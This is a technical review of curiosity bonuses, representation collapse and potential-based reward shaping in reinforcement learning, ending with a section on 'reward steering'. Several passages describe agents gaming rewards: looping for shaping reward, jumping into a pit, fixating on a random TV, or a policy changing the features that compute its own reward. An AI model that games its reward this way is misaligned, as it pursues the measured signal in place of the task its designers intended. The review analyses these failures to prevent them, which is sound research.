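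Seo and colleagues attribute the random encoder's advantage to its stable features. However, it also beat a frozen network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Stable features can therefore still suit a task poorly, perhaps here because photographs look so unlike simulated robots. Isolating the effect of stability would require comparing two encoders trained identically on the agent's own images until one is frozen and the other keeps training.

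RND is further evidence that frozen features can support difficult exploration. On Montezuma's Revenge, it reached a mean score of 8,152, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

A frozen encoder needs careful input scaling to work this well because its weights cannot adjust to the brightness or contrast of the images. Burda and colleagues warn that without scaling, its features may vary so little that they carry almost no information. They therefore subtract a running mean from each input, divide by a running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They also scale the reward, as in the curiosity study.

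### Evidence for learning

*BYOL-Explore* takes the opposite approach and trains the encoder and the predictor on the same error that rewards the agent. Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. An encoder computes the features of each observation, and a recurrent network combines them with past actions into a summary of the episode so far.
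2. A second recurrent network starts from this summary and reads the actions that the agent took next. Without seeing any later observations, it predicts their features up to 8 steps ahead on Atari, or 10 in 3D tasks.
3. An EMA copy of the encoder, with τ = 0.99, computes the actual features of those observations.
4. The system scales the predicted and actual vectors to length 1 and takes the squared distance between them. The encoder and predictor train to reduce this distance, with a stop-gradient on the EMA copy's output.
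5. The reward for reaching an observation is the sum of the errors in all predictions of it. The system divides this by a running standard deviation and sets below-average rewards to zero.

The policy and the critic share the encoder and the first recurrent network, so the prediction loss also shapes the features the agent acts on.

Guo and colleagues tested the system on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore and on DM-HARD-8, a set of eight 3D tasks in which the agent must handle objects in the right order to reach an apple. The table gives mean scores as a percentage of human performance, with each game or task capped at 100%. All agents also received the task reward.

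| Agent | Atari | DM-HARD-8 |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL-Explore | 93.6 | 69.9 |
| With a frozen random target | 6.8 | 19.9 |
| With separate encoders for policy and bonus | 80.8 | Not tested |
| With predictions one step ahead only | 97.5 | 50.6 |
| RND | 78.3 | 14.4 |
| ICM | 57.4 | 12.4 |
| No bonus | 63.4 | 7.1 |

Guo and colleagues conclude from the second row that learned targets are vital, which is right for their own system, but the Atari scores do not support a general case against frozen features. The agent with the frozen target scored far below the agent without any bonus, so the bonus and its training loss must have prevented learning that would otherwise have happened. RND, whose target is also a frozen random network, scored 78.3.

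Combining random features with forward prediction does not explain the failure either. In the RND experiments, Burda and colleagues also tested a forward model that predicts frozen random features. It scored 3,371 on the game Gravitar and 1,712 on Venture, while the frozen version of BYOL-Explore scored 402 and 31. The two studies used different algorithms and training lengths, but a gap this large suggests that the frozen target interacts badly with some other part of BYOL-Explore.

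One possible explanation is the shared encoder. On Atari, Guo and colleagues multiply the prediction loss by five before adding it to the policy's loss, so with a frozen target, the policy's own layers are strongly trained to predict random features. Training an agent with a frozen target and separate encoders would test this explanation. Another possible explanation is reward scaling. If the frozen network gives nearly the same features for every screen, all prediction errors are small, and dividing them by their standard deviation turns meaningless differences into full-sized rewards.

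The separate-encoder version in the table had a learned target, and its lower score suggests that learned features help partly by giving the policy better inputs. Comparing the full system with RND therefore overstates how much learned features improve the reward itself.

The 3D results are stronger evidence for learning the features. The frozen version and RND both reached the maximum score on a task that mainly requires the agent to move around, but the frozen version scored almost nothing on tasks such as throwing an object across a gap. Guo and colleagues argue that random features reward movement through space, because a new viewpoint changes the whole image, but give the agent little reason to handle objects. However, ICM also learns its features and did no better than RND, so what the encoder learns to predict matters at least as much as whether it learns.

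### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. A random network can keep most of what matters in a simple Atari screen, but may barely respond to a small object in a detailed 3D scene. Training time also matters, because a learned encoder starts from random weights too and needs data before it can improve on them. Seo and colleagues report their compute comparison at 500,000 steps, while even the shorter, single-task runs of BYOL-Explore processed more than a billion. A short experiment therefore shows most of the harm from feature drift but little of the benefit of better features.

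The type of bonus affects how much harm drift does. A nearest-neighbour bonus has no part that can adapt to new features, so if the encoder doubles every distance, the reward of a remote state rises by almost log 2 (0.69) even though the agent has learned nothing new. A prediction bonus recovers from drift once the predictor has learned the new features. BYOL-Explore makes this easier by training the predictor and encoder together, spreading each change in the target over about a hundred updates, and scaling all vectors to length 1. The scaling keeps each error between 0 and 4 however large the features grow, but it does not remove the effect of a rotation.

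Guo and colleagues varied τ on the 3D tasks and found that performance was fairly robust to it, with the best results at 0.99. This is close to a direct test of delay in a reward, but τ also determines the targets the encoder learns from, so a change in score could come from better features instead of a steadier reward.

Frozen features are not a safe default, even for simple tasks. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) tested several bonuses on DeepSea, the grid problem mentioned earlier. On the smallest grid, the algorithm A2C averaged 0.93 without a bonus, 0.87 with ICM (learned features) and 0.06 with RND (frozen features). All the bonuses had the same weight relative to the task reward, so RND's low score may be due to an unsuitable scale. The results also do not favour learned features in general,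 because RIDE, which rewards large changes in learned features, scored 0.00.

### Why learned features do not have to collapse

An encoder trained to make its own features predictable can minimise its loss by giving every observation the same features, which is called representation collapse. The predictor would then make no errors, and the curiosity reward would be zero everywhere. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains why training need not end in collapse.

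They consider an environment with n states and give each state k features, which form one row of a matrix Φ. (This Φ is not the shaping potential.) A k × k matrix P predicts the next state's features from the current ones, so the predictions for all states are the rows of A = ΦP. The loss L is the average squared difference between these predictions and the features of the states that follow. Two conditions are essential: P is always the best predictor for the current features, and a stop-gradient prevents the encoder from changing the targets to match the predictions. The proof is short:

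1. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the predictions A, with the targets held constant. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to P is ΦᵀG.
2. Because P is optimal, this gradient is zero: ΦᵀG = 0.
3. Because of the stop-gradient, the features change only through the predictions: dΦ/dt = −GPᵀ.
4. Multiplying by Φᵀ gives Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = −(ΦᵀG)Pᵀ = 0.
5. The rate of change of ΦᵀΦ is Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) plus its transpose, and both are zero.

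So ΦᵀΦ stays constant throughout training. Each column of Φ lists one feature's values across all states. The diagonal entries of ΦᵀΦ are the squared lengths of these columns, and the other entries determine the angles between them. The columns can therefore rotate together, but they cannot shrink to zero or line up with one another.

Complete collapse, in which every state has the same features, would make all the columns parallel, so it is impossible with two or more features that start out non-parallel. A single feature can still collapse. Suppose an agent moves between two rooms and stays in its current room with a probability of 0.9 at each step. One feature starts at 1 in the first room and 0 in the second. Training moves it from (1, 0) toward (0.71, 0.71), where its length is still 1 but it no longer distinguishes the rooms, and the prediction error is zero. If a second feature starts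 at (0, 1), training leaves both features unchanged and the rooms remain distinct. The prediction error then averages 0.18 per step because the timing of room changes is unpredictable.

The proof also shows how the features can shrink when either condition fails. If gradients flow into the targets, the sum of all squared features falls at the rate 4L, so the features keep shrinking as long as any prediction error remains. If the stop-gradient stays but random errors disturb an otherwise optimal P, the features shrink on average.

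Tang and colleagues tested the conditions on 100 randomly generated environments, with two features that started perpendicular. With the stop-gradient and the optimal predictor, the features stayed nearly perpendicular. Removing the stop-gradient or adding noise to the predictor made them begin to line up. More noise made this worse, as did larger learning rates, which depart further from the continuous time that the proof assumes. Real systems only approximate an optimal predictor, usually by making it much smaller than the encoder so that it learns faster, which is the separation of learning speeds discussed earlier.

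An EMA copy is not necessary to prevent collapse in this model. The proof holds with or without one, as long as the predictor is optimal for the targets in use. Tang and colleagues also measured how much the features reveal about the environment's transitions. This measure rose similarly with a moving copy and with no copy, but with a frozen copy it rose less and sometimes fell during training. This agrees with the poor results of frozen targets in the 3D tasks.

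The guarantee that the measure rises also assumes that the agent visits all states equally often, that the features start out perpendicular and of equal length, and that each transition is as likely as its reverse. Exploration tasks often break the last assumption, for example when the agent opens a door that it cannot close. In simulations without this symmetry, the measure usually still rose, but not always steadily.

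The most important assumption for exploration is that the policy is fixed, because a curiosity reward is meant to change the policy by rewarding the agent for reaching transitions that the predictor gets wrong. The argument that ΦᵀΦ stays constant would still hold at each moment if the predictor instantly became optimal for the new data. But the policy keeps moving the data to where the predictor is worst, so this condition, which prevents collapse, is hardest to meet when the bonus works as intended. The model also gives each state its own row of features, whereas in a neural network an update for one state changes the features of others. BYOL-Explore's results show that a practical system can avoid harmful collapse under these conditions, but no theorem here guarantees it.

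### The television that the agent controls

Some prediction errors never disappear, whether the features are frozen or learned. Burda and colleagues list four causes of error in a curiosity bonus. Only the first, too little data, indicates novelty. The other three are randomness in the outcome, a model that cannot represent the correct answer, and training that fails to find it.

Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a maze of nine rooms. The agent never found the goal without a bonus, but with a curiosity bonus it usually learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-dynamics features, although in some runs the agent eventually reached the goal reliably.

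An agent rewarded for prediction error can earn more by switching channels on the television than by exploring a new room. Suppose that even the best prediction of the next channel leaves an error of 1. At γ = 0.99, an agent that keeps switching channels collects a return of 100. If the bonus for an unexplored room starts at 10 and halves with each visit, all visits together are worth less than 20. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) gives the general result that, with unlimited experience, a bonus based on prediction error converges to the entropy of the transition instead of to zero.

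Learning inverse-dynamics features can remove noise unrelated to the agent's actions, such as flickering pixels in the background. It does not help with a television whose picture changes when the agent presses a button. The changed picture is evidence that the agent pressed the button, so training an encoder to identify the action can lead it to represent the picture.

RND avoids much of the problem by predicting features of the current screen, which are a fixed function of that screen. If the television has 20 channels, the predictor can learn all 20 and the bonus fades. To isolate this benefit on Montezuma's Revenge, Burda and colleagues changed only the prediction task, using a forward model instead, and kept the random features, the separate value estimates and the scaling. The forward-model version scored 400, compared with 8,152 for RND. The forward-model agent ended up moving back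 and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so near a doorway the forward model could not predict which room the agent would be in after the next step, and the bonus persisted there as it would in front of a randomly changing television.

RND still has trouble if the noise is varied enough. Jarrett and colleagues note that its predictor may never learn the features of a screen full of random pixels. A nearest-neighbour bonus has the same weakness. If noise spreads over q dimensions of the feature space, the typical distance between neighbours shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/q), where N is the number of samples, so halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many samples when q = 10.

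Jarrett and colleagues propose to separate noise from novelty after the outcome is known. A network takes the outcome as input and produces a code for whatever the agent could not have predicted, such as the channel a television randomly switches to. The forward model then reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and the code. Once the model has learned what each channel shows, it makes no further error and the television stops producing reward. The code must be independent of the state and action, because otherwise it could copy the outcome and remove the reward for everything the agent has yet to learn. Adding the method to BYOL-Explore improved exploration in hard Atari games with randomly repeated actions, and preserved performance on Montezuma's Revenge without them.

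Another solution is to reward what the agent learns from an outcome. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse bonuses equal to the information gain, which is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about the parameters of its environment:

r = H(parameters before the transition) − H(parameters after it)

where H is entropy. Suppose an agent estimates the mean of a quantity from noisy measurements, and both the noise and its initial uncertainty have variance 1. The first measurement gives an information gain of ½ log 2, or 0.35, and the hundredth a gain of about 0.005. The expected squared prediction error falls only from 2 to 1.01, so a curiosity bonus would go on rewarding the agent for measuring a quantity it already knows well.

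Caron and colleagues prove that such bonuses converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the dynamics and rewards. They also treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state, much as SOFE does with visit counts. Their planning method, which uses information gain to choose actions, substantially outperformed other methods in environments with sparse rewards or no task. An encoder that changes during training would complicate this approach, because beliefs about how the old features evolve may not apply to the new ones. Frozen features would avoid that problem, provided they retain what the agent needs to learn.

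### Separate policies for exploration and for the task

If a bonus must change, a system can at least keep it out of the estimates on which the final behaviour depends. RND does this in part. It trains separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus, but a single policy still has to follow their sum. Separate estimates allow different discount factors and let the bonus include novelty beyond the end of an episode. However, Burda and colleagues found no benefit over a single estimate when both rewards stopped at the end of the episode.

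Decoupled reinforcement learning (DeRL), by Schäfer and colleagues, also separates the policies. An exploration policy trains on the task reward plus λ times the bonus and collects all the data. A second policy learns from these data using only the task reward. Its critic is therefore trained on a fixed reward, so the drift δ in the earlier bounds is zero for that critic, although the data still change as the exploration policy changes.

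The separation made the bonus weight less critical. On the smallest DeepSea grid, the researchers varied the weight λ from 0.01 to 100, and two of the three decoupled algorithms came close to the best possible score for almost every value. They also built Hallway, a task in which exploration conflicts with the goal because the agent has to stop at a goal cell while unexplored cells may lie beyond it. No algorithm learned much in Hallway with very small or very large weights. In some of the harder tasks, decoupled agents reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best ordinary agents.

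Schäfer and colleagues also varied how fast the bonus faded, by changing the learning rate of the prediction network or how much each visit added to the visit count. If the bonus faded too fast, the agents explored too little, and if it faded too slowly, it disrupted training. The decoupled versions of A2C and DQN worked across a wider range of speeds than the ordinary algorithms, particularly with count-based bonuses on DeepSea.

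Decoupling has its own drawback, because the task policy must learn from actions that a different policy chose. To correct for this, the actor-critic versions weight each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. The ratio becomes extreme when the policies differ widely, and sharp changes in it appeared to coincide with drops in performance. The DQN version uses no such weights and failed on Hallway, with average scores around or below zero. Training the exploration policy on the bonus alone drove the policies further apart. The task policy still solved the small DeepSea grid from this data, even though the exploration policy never earned high returns. It did worse on Hallway.

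Schäfer and colleagues reduced the mismatch by penalising the difference between the two policies' action probabilities, which made returns less variable. But a strong penalty also pulls the task policy toward behaviour shaped by the changing bonus, which restores some of the dependence that the separation was meant to remove.

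## Does reward shaping keep its guarantee when the potential changes?

DeRL protects the task policy from a changing bonus by training a second policy to explore. Potential-based shaping needs only one policy, because the added rewards cancel almost completely along any path the agent takes. As before, the added reward for a step from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding the shaping term F to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any fixed potential Φ, even a badly wrong one. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except rescaling the task reward may make a suboptimal policy look best.

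To prove the first part, suppose the agent visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Its discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears twice with opposite signs. In a task that never ends, the term γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as the potential is bounded. Shaping then lowers the return from s₀ by Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The optimal values become Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), and since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the best action stays the best.

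The bicycle agent could gain reward by riding in circles because it was rewarded for moving toward the goal and not penalized for moving away. With potential-based shaping, a loop of L steps that returns to s₀ adds (γ^L − 1)Φ(s₀), which *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes as almost zero. With γ = 0.99, L = 10 and Φ(s₀) = −1, the agent gains about 0.096 per loop. If it loops forever, the discounted gains add up to −Φ(s₀) = 1, but it would receive the same total shaping reward on any other path, so it has no reason to circle.

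### Which version of the potential each term needs

If the potential comes from a network in training, it may change between the agent's arrival in a state and its departure. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the cancellation survives if the reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The system reads the potential of each state once, on arrival, and uses that number twice. It adds the number (times γ) on the step into the state and subtracts it on the step out, so it has to remember only one number between steps.

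Suppose an agent goes from A to B and back to A, with no discounting. The potential of A is always 0. The potential of B is 1 when the agent arrives and falls to 0 before it leaves.

| Step | Current potential in both terms | Value at arrival kept |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| B to A | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Whole loop | 1 | 0 |

If both terms use the current potential, the agent receives a net shaping reward of 1 for completing the loop, even though it ends where it started. If B's potential recovered while the agent was in A, the agent could receive another 1 on the next loop.

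For the general case, let Φ_k be the version of the potential at step k, and suppose the system uses it for both terms of that step. The potential of s_k then enters the sum as γ^kΦ_{k−1}(s_k) on arrival and as −γ^kΦ_k(s_k) on departure. The total over T steps is

γ^TΦ_{T−1}(s_T) − Φ₀(s₀) + Σ γ^k[Φ_{k−1}(s_k) − Φ_k(s_k)]

with the sum running from k = 1 to T − 1. This sum is the leftover, and it depends on the agent's path. It rewards the agent for being in states whose potential is falling and penalises it for being in states whose potential is rising. For a potential that is still learning, that is the wrong way round: when training reveals that a state is closer to the goal than it seemed, the agent pays for being there. If no potential changes by more than δ per step, the leftover is at most γδ/(1 − γ) in either direction, or 0.99 for δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. It disappears if the system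 updates the potential only between episodes.

With the arrival rule, the cancellation holds no matter what changes the potential, including the agent's own behaviour. Φ(s₀, t₀) is fixed when an episode starts, so the agent cannot gain within that episode by raising or lowering later potentials. Bahrpeyma nevertheless warns against claiming invariance in the original environment when the potential depends on the learner's own weights, replay buffer or policy. One problem is that each policy may then have its own potential. If Φ always equalled the current policy's value, the shaped return from any starting state would be zero for every policy, good or bad. A second problem is that the shaped reward depends on quantities that the critic does not see.

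Before Devlin and Kudenko's proof, some researchers held that an agent could not converge until its potential had converged. To test this, Devlin and Kudenko used a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, with a task reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. Each time the agent entered a state, they gave that state a new random potential between 0 and 50. In a second version, the potential lay between 0 and the state's distance to the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Agents in both versions learned the 41-step route, although the potentials never converged.

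Agents with shaping learned more slowly than agents without it. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns which policies are optimal and does not guarantee faster learning or low variance. In the first version of the test, each shaping reward is the difference of two independent random numbers, with a standard deviation of about 20 against a task reward of −1. These rewards cancel over a path, but Q-learning learns from single steps. The test is also milder than steady drift, because the average potential of each state stays fixed.

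With more than one agent, the guarantee is that shaping doesn't change the set of Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In a two-player coordination game, unshaped agents found the best equilibrium less than 10% of the time, and agents with random shaping found it more often.

### When the episode ends

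In an episode that ends after N steps, the sum of the shaping rewards includes the term γ^NΦ(s_N), which depends on where the agent finishes. Suppose there is no discounting, and an episode ends with a task reward of 1 at the goal or 0 at the bottom of a pit. If a learned potential is 0.2 at the goal and 1.5 in the pit, the shaped returns are 1.2 and 1.5 before subtracting Φ(s₀), which is the same for both, so the agent gets a higher return by jumping into the pit.

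The standard remedy, from Grześ (2017), sets the potential of every terminal state to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step normally subtracts the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. A network will not learn these zeros by itself, so the system has to impose them.

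Time limits need separate treatment. In the navigation tasks of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, an episode stops after at most 324 steps, and the state where time runs out keeps its ordinary potential. At γ = 0.99, this leaves about 4% of that state's potential in the return.

Setting the potential to zero at terminal states can mislead an agent early in training. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, a step into any terminal state earns −Φ(s), which is positive even if the terminal state is a pool of lava. The paper therefore predicts that shaping increases deaths while the policy is still close to random. The total shaping reward is the same whether the agent dies or succeeds, but the agent has not learned this yet.

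Adding a constant c to every non-terminal potential lowers the reward of an ordinary step by c(1 − γ) and that of a terminal step by c. The discounted return of every episode that ends in a terminal state then falls by exactly c, so the ranking of these episodes stays the same. With c = 5 and γ = 0.99, however, the reward falls by 0.05 on an ordinary step and by 5 on the last one. Bahrpeyma cites an experiment in which such a shift measurably improved deep reinforcement learning. An encoder in training can cause a similar shift at any update, and the theorem does not cover how this affects learning.

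Zero terminal potentials have another drawback. If only the goal gives a task reward, all episodes that end without reaching it receive the same return, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) drops the zero terminal potentials, and with them the guarantee, so that shaping has a stronger effect on learning speed. Zero terminal potentials also make shaping useless to an algorithm that compares only whole-episode totals. In the critic-free language-model algorithm mentioned earlier, all responses to a query start from the same state, so without discounting, shaping would add the same total to each response's score and leave the comparison unchanged.

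### Recomputing shaping rewards in a replay buffer

Keeping the value at arrival is no longer enough when the critic learns from a replay buffer, because the critic combines transitions from different times. In the loop example, the buffer might contain an early arrival at B, when B's potential was 1, and a departure from a later visit that began when B's potential was 0. Each reward was correct when it was recorded, but together they again add up to 1.

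Recomputing only the arrival terms also fails. With B's new potential of 0, the step from A to B earns 0, while the step back still subtracts the stored value of 1, so the loop costs 1. Bahrpeyma recommends distinguishing this mismatch from a consistent recomputation, in which one current version Φ_m supplies both terms:

F = γΦ_m(s′) − Φ_m(s)

At that update, this is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential. The correct values are Q*(s, a) − Φ_m(s), which rank the actions in the same order as the original task. Müller and Kudenko's relabelling follows this rule. Switching to the next version of the potential keeps this ranking but shifts every correct value in s by Φ_m(s) − Φ_{m+1}(s), so the critic has to keep adjusting to a changing offset.

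Until the critic has adjusted to a change in the potential, it can rank actions incorrectly. Suppose that with γ = 0.9, going left is worth 5 and going right is worth 4.8. An update then raises the potential of the state on the right by 0.5 and changes nothing else. The shaping reward for going right rises by 0.45, but the critic still has the old estimate for the state it leads to. The training target for going right therefore becomes 5.25, higher than the value of going left. The target returns to 4.8 only after the critic has lowered its estimate for that state by 0.5.

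Subtracting the newest potential from the critic's network output to avoid the lag would also cancel the shaping. If the critic's estimate were N(s, a) − Φ_m(s), where N is the trained network and Φ_m is the newest potential, the potentials in the reward would cancel those in the estimates, and N would learn exactly as if there were no shaping. Shaping can guide the agent only while the critic has not yet learned to account for the potential. This agrees with Wiewiora's (2003) proof, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that under a fixed potential, a shaped agent whose value table starts at zero makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose table starts at Φ(s). Devlin and Kudenko proved that no starting table can reproduce a changing potential, since the later changes are unknown at the start.

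### A learned score as reward and as potential

Müller and Kudenko tested how much the guarantee helps when the potential comes from an unreliable learned model. They compared their shaping method with one that adds a learned score directly to the task reward. Shaping sped up learning in all five robot tasks. Adding the score directly helped about as much in two of them, but interfered with learning a good policy in the other three.

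In two further tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the vision language model's choices were no better than chance, but shaping still did slightly better than the task reward alone. To control label quality in the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model's answers with correct ones and reversed a chosen share of them. When they reversed every answer, the potential pushed the agent away from the goal and slowed its early learning, but the agent still learned the task. Clear gains in learning speed began at 60% correct answers. These results support using a doubtful learned score as a potential rather than as a reward, at least when a reliable task reward exists.

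### The agent's own value estimate as potential

The bootstrapped potential of Adamczyk and colleagues is Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a), with a constant η. For a table updated in full sweeps, they prove convergence if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). If V* is the optimal value without shaping, the critic's state values settle at V*/(1 + η) and the potential at ηV*/(1 + η). (The printed theorem omits the η in the second numerator, but the proof gives this result.)

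At γ = 0.99, the upper limit for η is 0.005. On 40 Atari games, the best overall setting was about 2, roughly 400 times that limit. The median score, as a percentage of human performance, rose from 45% to 60%. With the best non-zero η for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in 6. However, choosing the best of six settings after seeing the results overstates the benefit.

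An example suggests why such large values can work. Take two states that always lead to each other and have equal rewards, so their correct values are equal. With η = 2, a full update multiplies the difference between their estimates by

−η − γ(1 + η) = −4.97

and the table diverges. But if each update moves the estimates only a fraction α of the way to their targets, the factor is 1 − 5.97α, and the difference shrinks for any α below about 0.33. Neural networks usually learn in much smaller steps. Adamczyk and colleagues also show that, for the simplest rule for learning state values, this shaping is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. Some of the gain on Atari may therefore come from larger effective steps. A comparison with an unshaped agent at a retuned learning rate would help to settle this.

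Adamczyk and colleagues expected a target network to provide a steadier potential, but the current network performed much better. The two-state example offers one explanation. Suppose the critic fits its targets completely between copies. The difference between the two estimates then grows about fivefold at each copy if the delayed copy supplies the potential, but shrinks to a fifth if the current network does. With the current network, the term −Φ(s) counteracts an estimate that is too high as soon as it rises. This is the same restraining loop as before, and delay weakens its correction.

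### Exploration bonuses in shaping form

A curiosity bonus is not normally a difference of potentials, so it can change the optimal policy. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced a conversion called PBIM. The agent receives each bonus F_n as usual until the last step of an episode of N steps, when the system subtracts

Σ F_n / γ^(N−1−n)

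with the sum running over all earlier steps. Dividing by the power of γ makes up for discounting, so the bonuses and the deduction add up to exactly zero. The conversion uses only the amounts already paid, and the network that computes the bonus may therefore change during the episode.

The bonus must not depend on later actions. Most curiosity bonuses meet this condition when the agent receives them, but recomputing an old bonus with an encoder trained on the rest of the episode could make it depend on later actions.

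In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) generalised PBIM to allow deductions at other times, such as a fixed number of steps after each bonus. They tested it in a small maze where the agent must fetch a key and open a door. The bonus for a state fell with each visit. The table gives the average episode length at the end of training in the setting with the strongest incentive to linger, where episodes were capped at 640 steps.

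| Bonus | Steps per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 634.8 |
| Unconverted | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 634.7 |
| PBIM, with the average bonus subtracted first | 51.2 |
| Deduction one step later | 35.7 |

With the unconverted bonus, the agent learned to reach the goal but also to collect extra bonuses on the way. The one-step deduction removed that incentive. Plain PBIM also preserves the optimal policy, but the agent trained with it almost never reached the goal. This is probably because every episode ended with a large penalty, and an agent can learn to avoid the end of the episode before it learns that the bonuses cancel.

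That penalty becomes very large in long episodes. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step leads to a deduction of about 2.7 after 100 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the conversions to the RND bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. Agents with PBIM never scored a point. A one-step deduction avoided the very large penalties but still did worse than the unconverted bonus. Another method multiplied the bonus by a factor that fell to zero halfway through training. It did well at first, but its scores dropped sharply as the bonus neared zero and never recovered.

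Their own method, ADOPS, does not rely on exact cancellation. It keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus, and corrects the bonus only when it would reverse the critic's estimate of whether an action is good for the task reward. These value estimates are poor early in training, so one variant phases in the correction gradually. Over 20 runs of each, this variant scored significantly higher than the unconverted bonus. However, the proof that ADOPS preserves optimal policies relies on accurate value estimates, which are harder to obtain when the network that computes the bonus keeps changing.

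## Can a policy raise its reward by changing the features?

Potential-based shaping limits what an agent can gain from a changing potential, but most co-trained rewards have no such limit. A policy may earn more reward because its own learning has changed the features used to compute that reward, even though the behaviour the reward was meant to measure has not improved. Whether this effect, reward steering, can happen depends on how the policy affects the features and on whether training favours policies that change them in ways that raise the reward.

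### Three routes from the policy to the features

A policy can affect the features through gradients, shared weights or data. Gradients can do this if the reward is a differentiable function of weights that the policy also uses, because an optimiser that differentiates the whole objective can then raise the reward directly by adjusting those weights. A stop-gradient on the reward prevents this by blocking the gradient while leaving the reward's value unchanged.

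The shared-weight route stays open. Suppose a single weight w sets both the probability of action A, which is σ(w) for the sigmoid function σ, and the reward for A, which is w itself. The other action earns 0, so the expected reward is wσ(w), with the derivative

wσ′(w) + σ(w)

At w = −1 the two terms are −0.20 and 0.27. An optimiser that uses both terms raises w, which raises the reward for A. A stop-gradient on the reward leaves only the −0.20 term, so the update lowers w. This makes A rarer, but it also pushes the reward for A below −1. A small step of this kind slightly lowers the expected reward, which it was meant to raise. At w = 1 the remaining term is 0.20, so the same rule raises w and the reward for A.

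A developer can keep policy updates out of a shared encoder by putting a stop-gradient where the features enter the policy. *FoAViS* (2026), a study of a vision system that learns where to look, does this, so gradients from its policy loss never reach the shared layers. A critic that shares the encoder needs a stop-gradient too. Alternatively, the developer can compute the reward with separate weights, for instance by applying a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's features, to a frozen copy of a language model. Separation may reduce performance, as it did for BYOL-Explore on hard Atari games.

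A policy can change the features through the data it collects, even without gradients or shared weights. Suppose the reward is the brightness of a room minus the average brightness of recent images. If the average is 0.5, a room with a brightness of 0.6 earns 0.1. If the agent first spends time in the dark and the average falls to 0.2, the same room earns 0.4. Training the encoder on a fixed dataset prevents this. The reward for a given image may still change until the encoder converges, but the policy no longer affects those changes.

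| Measure | Closes gradient route | Closes shared-weight route | Closes data route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient on the reward | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-gradient on the policy's input features | No | Yes | No |
| Separate weights, with the policy's optimiser limited to its own | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed dataset for the encoder | No | No | Yes |

### The term that policy-gradient methods drop

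The expected return J(θ) is a sum over all possible episodes, each with a probability and a return R. If the features depend on the policy's weights θ, both the probability and the return change with θ, and the product rule gives

dJ/dθ = E[R Σ ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)] + E[Σ γᵗ (∂g/∂φ)(dφ(s_t)/dθ)]

The sums run over the steps of an episode, and g is a fixed reward head. The first term makes actions more likely if they led to high returns. The second describes how the reward for an unchanged episode responds to the change in its features. If w now stands for the encoder weights that the policy does not share, the response of the features is

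dφ/dθ = ∂φ/∂θ + (∂φ/∂w)(dw/dθ)

where ∂φ/∂θ comes from shared weights and dw/dθ from the policy's influence on the training data.

Ordinary policy-gradient methods keep only the first term of dJ/dθ. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the standard derivation assumes that only the policy depends on θ and treats everything else as constant. Letting gradients flow through the reward restores the shared-weight part of the second term but not the data part, which would require differentiating through the encoder's training. If the encoder always minimises a smooth loss L(w, θ), then

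dw/dθ = −(∂²L/∂w²)⁻¹ ∂²L/∂w∂θ

This is expensive to compute for a large network, and a developer is unlikely to include it by accident.

In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) derive the same kind of correction for the opposite purpose. Their correction makes the reward learner's updates account for how the policy will change, whereas steering would require the policy's updates to account for how the reward learner will change. The reward model learns from human comparisons of the policy's behaviour, so a change in the reward alters the policy and therefore which behaviour people compare. They argue that methods such as PEBBLE ignore this dependence. Their algorithm includes it when updating the reward, and needed up to 63% fewer samples on simulated robot tasks. The correction assumes that each reward has a unique best policy.

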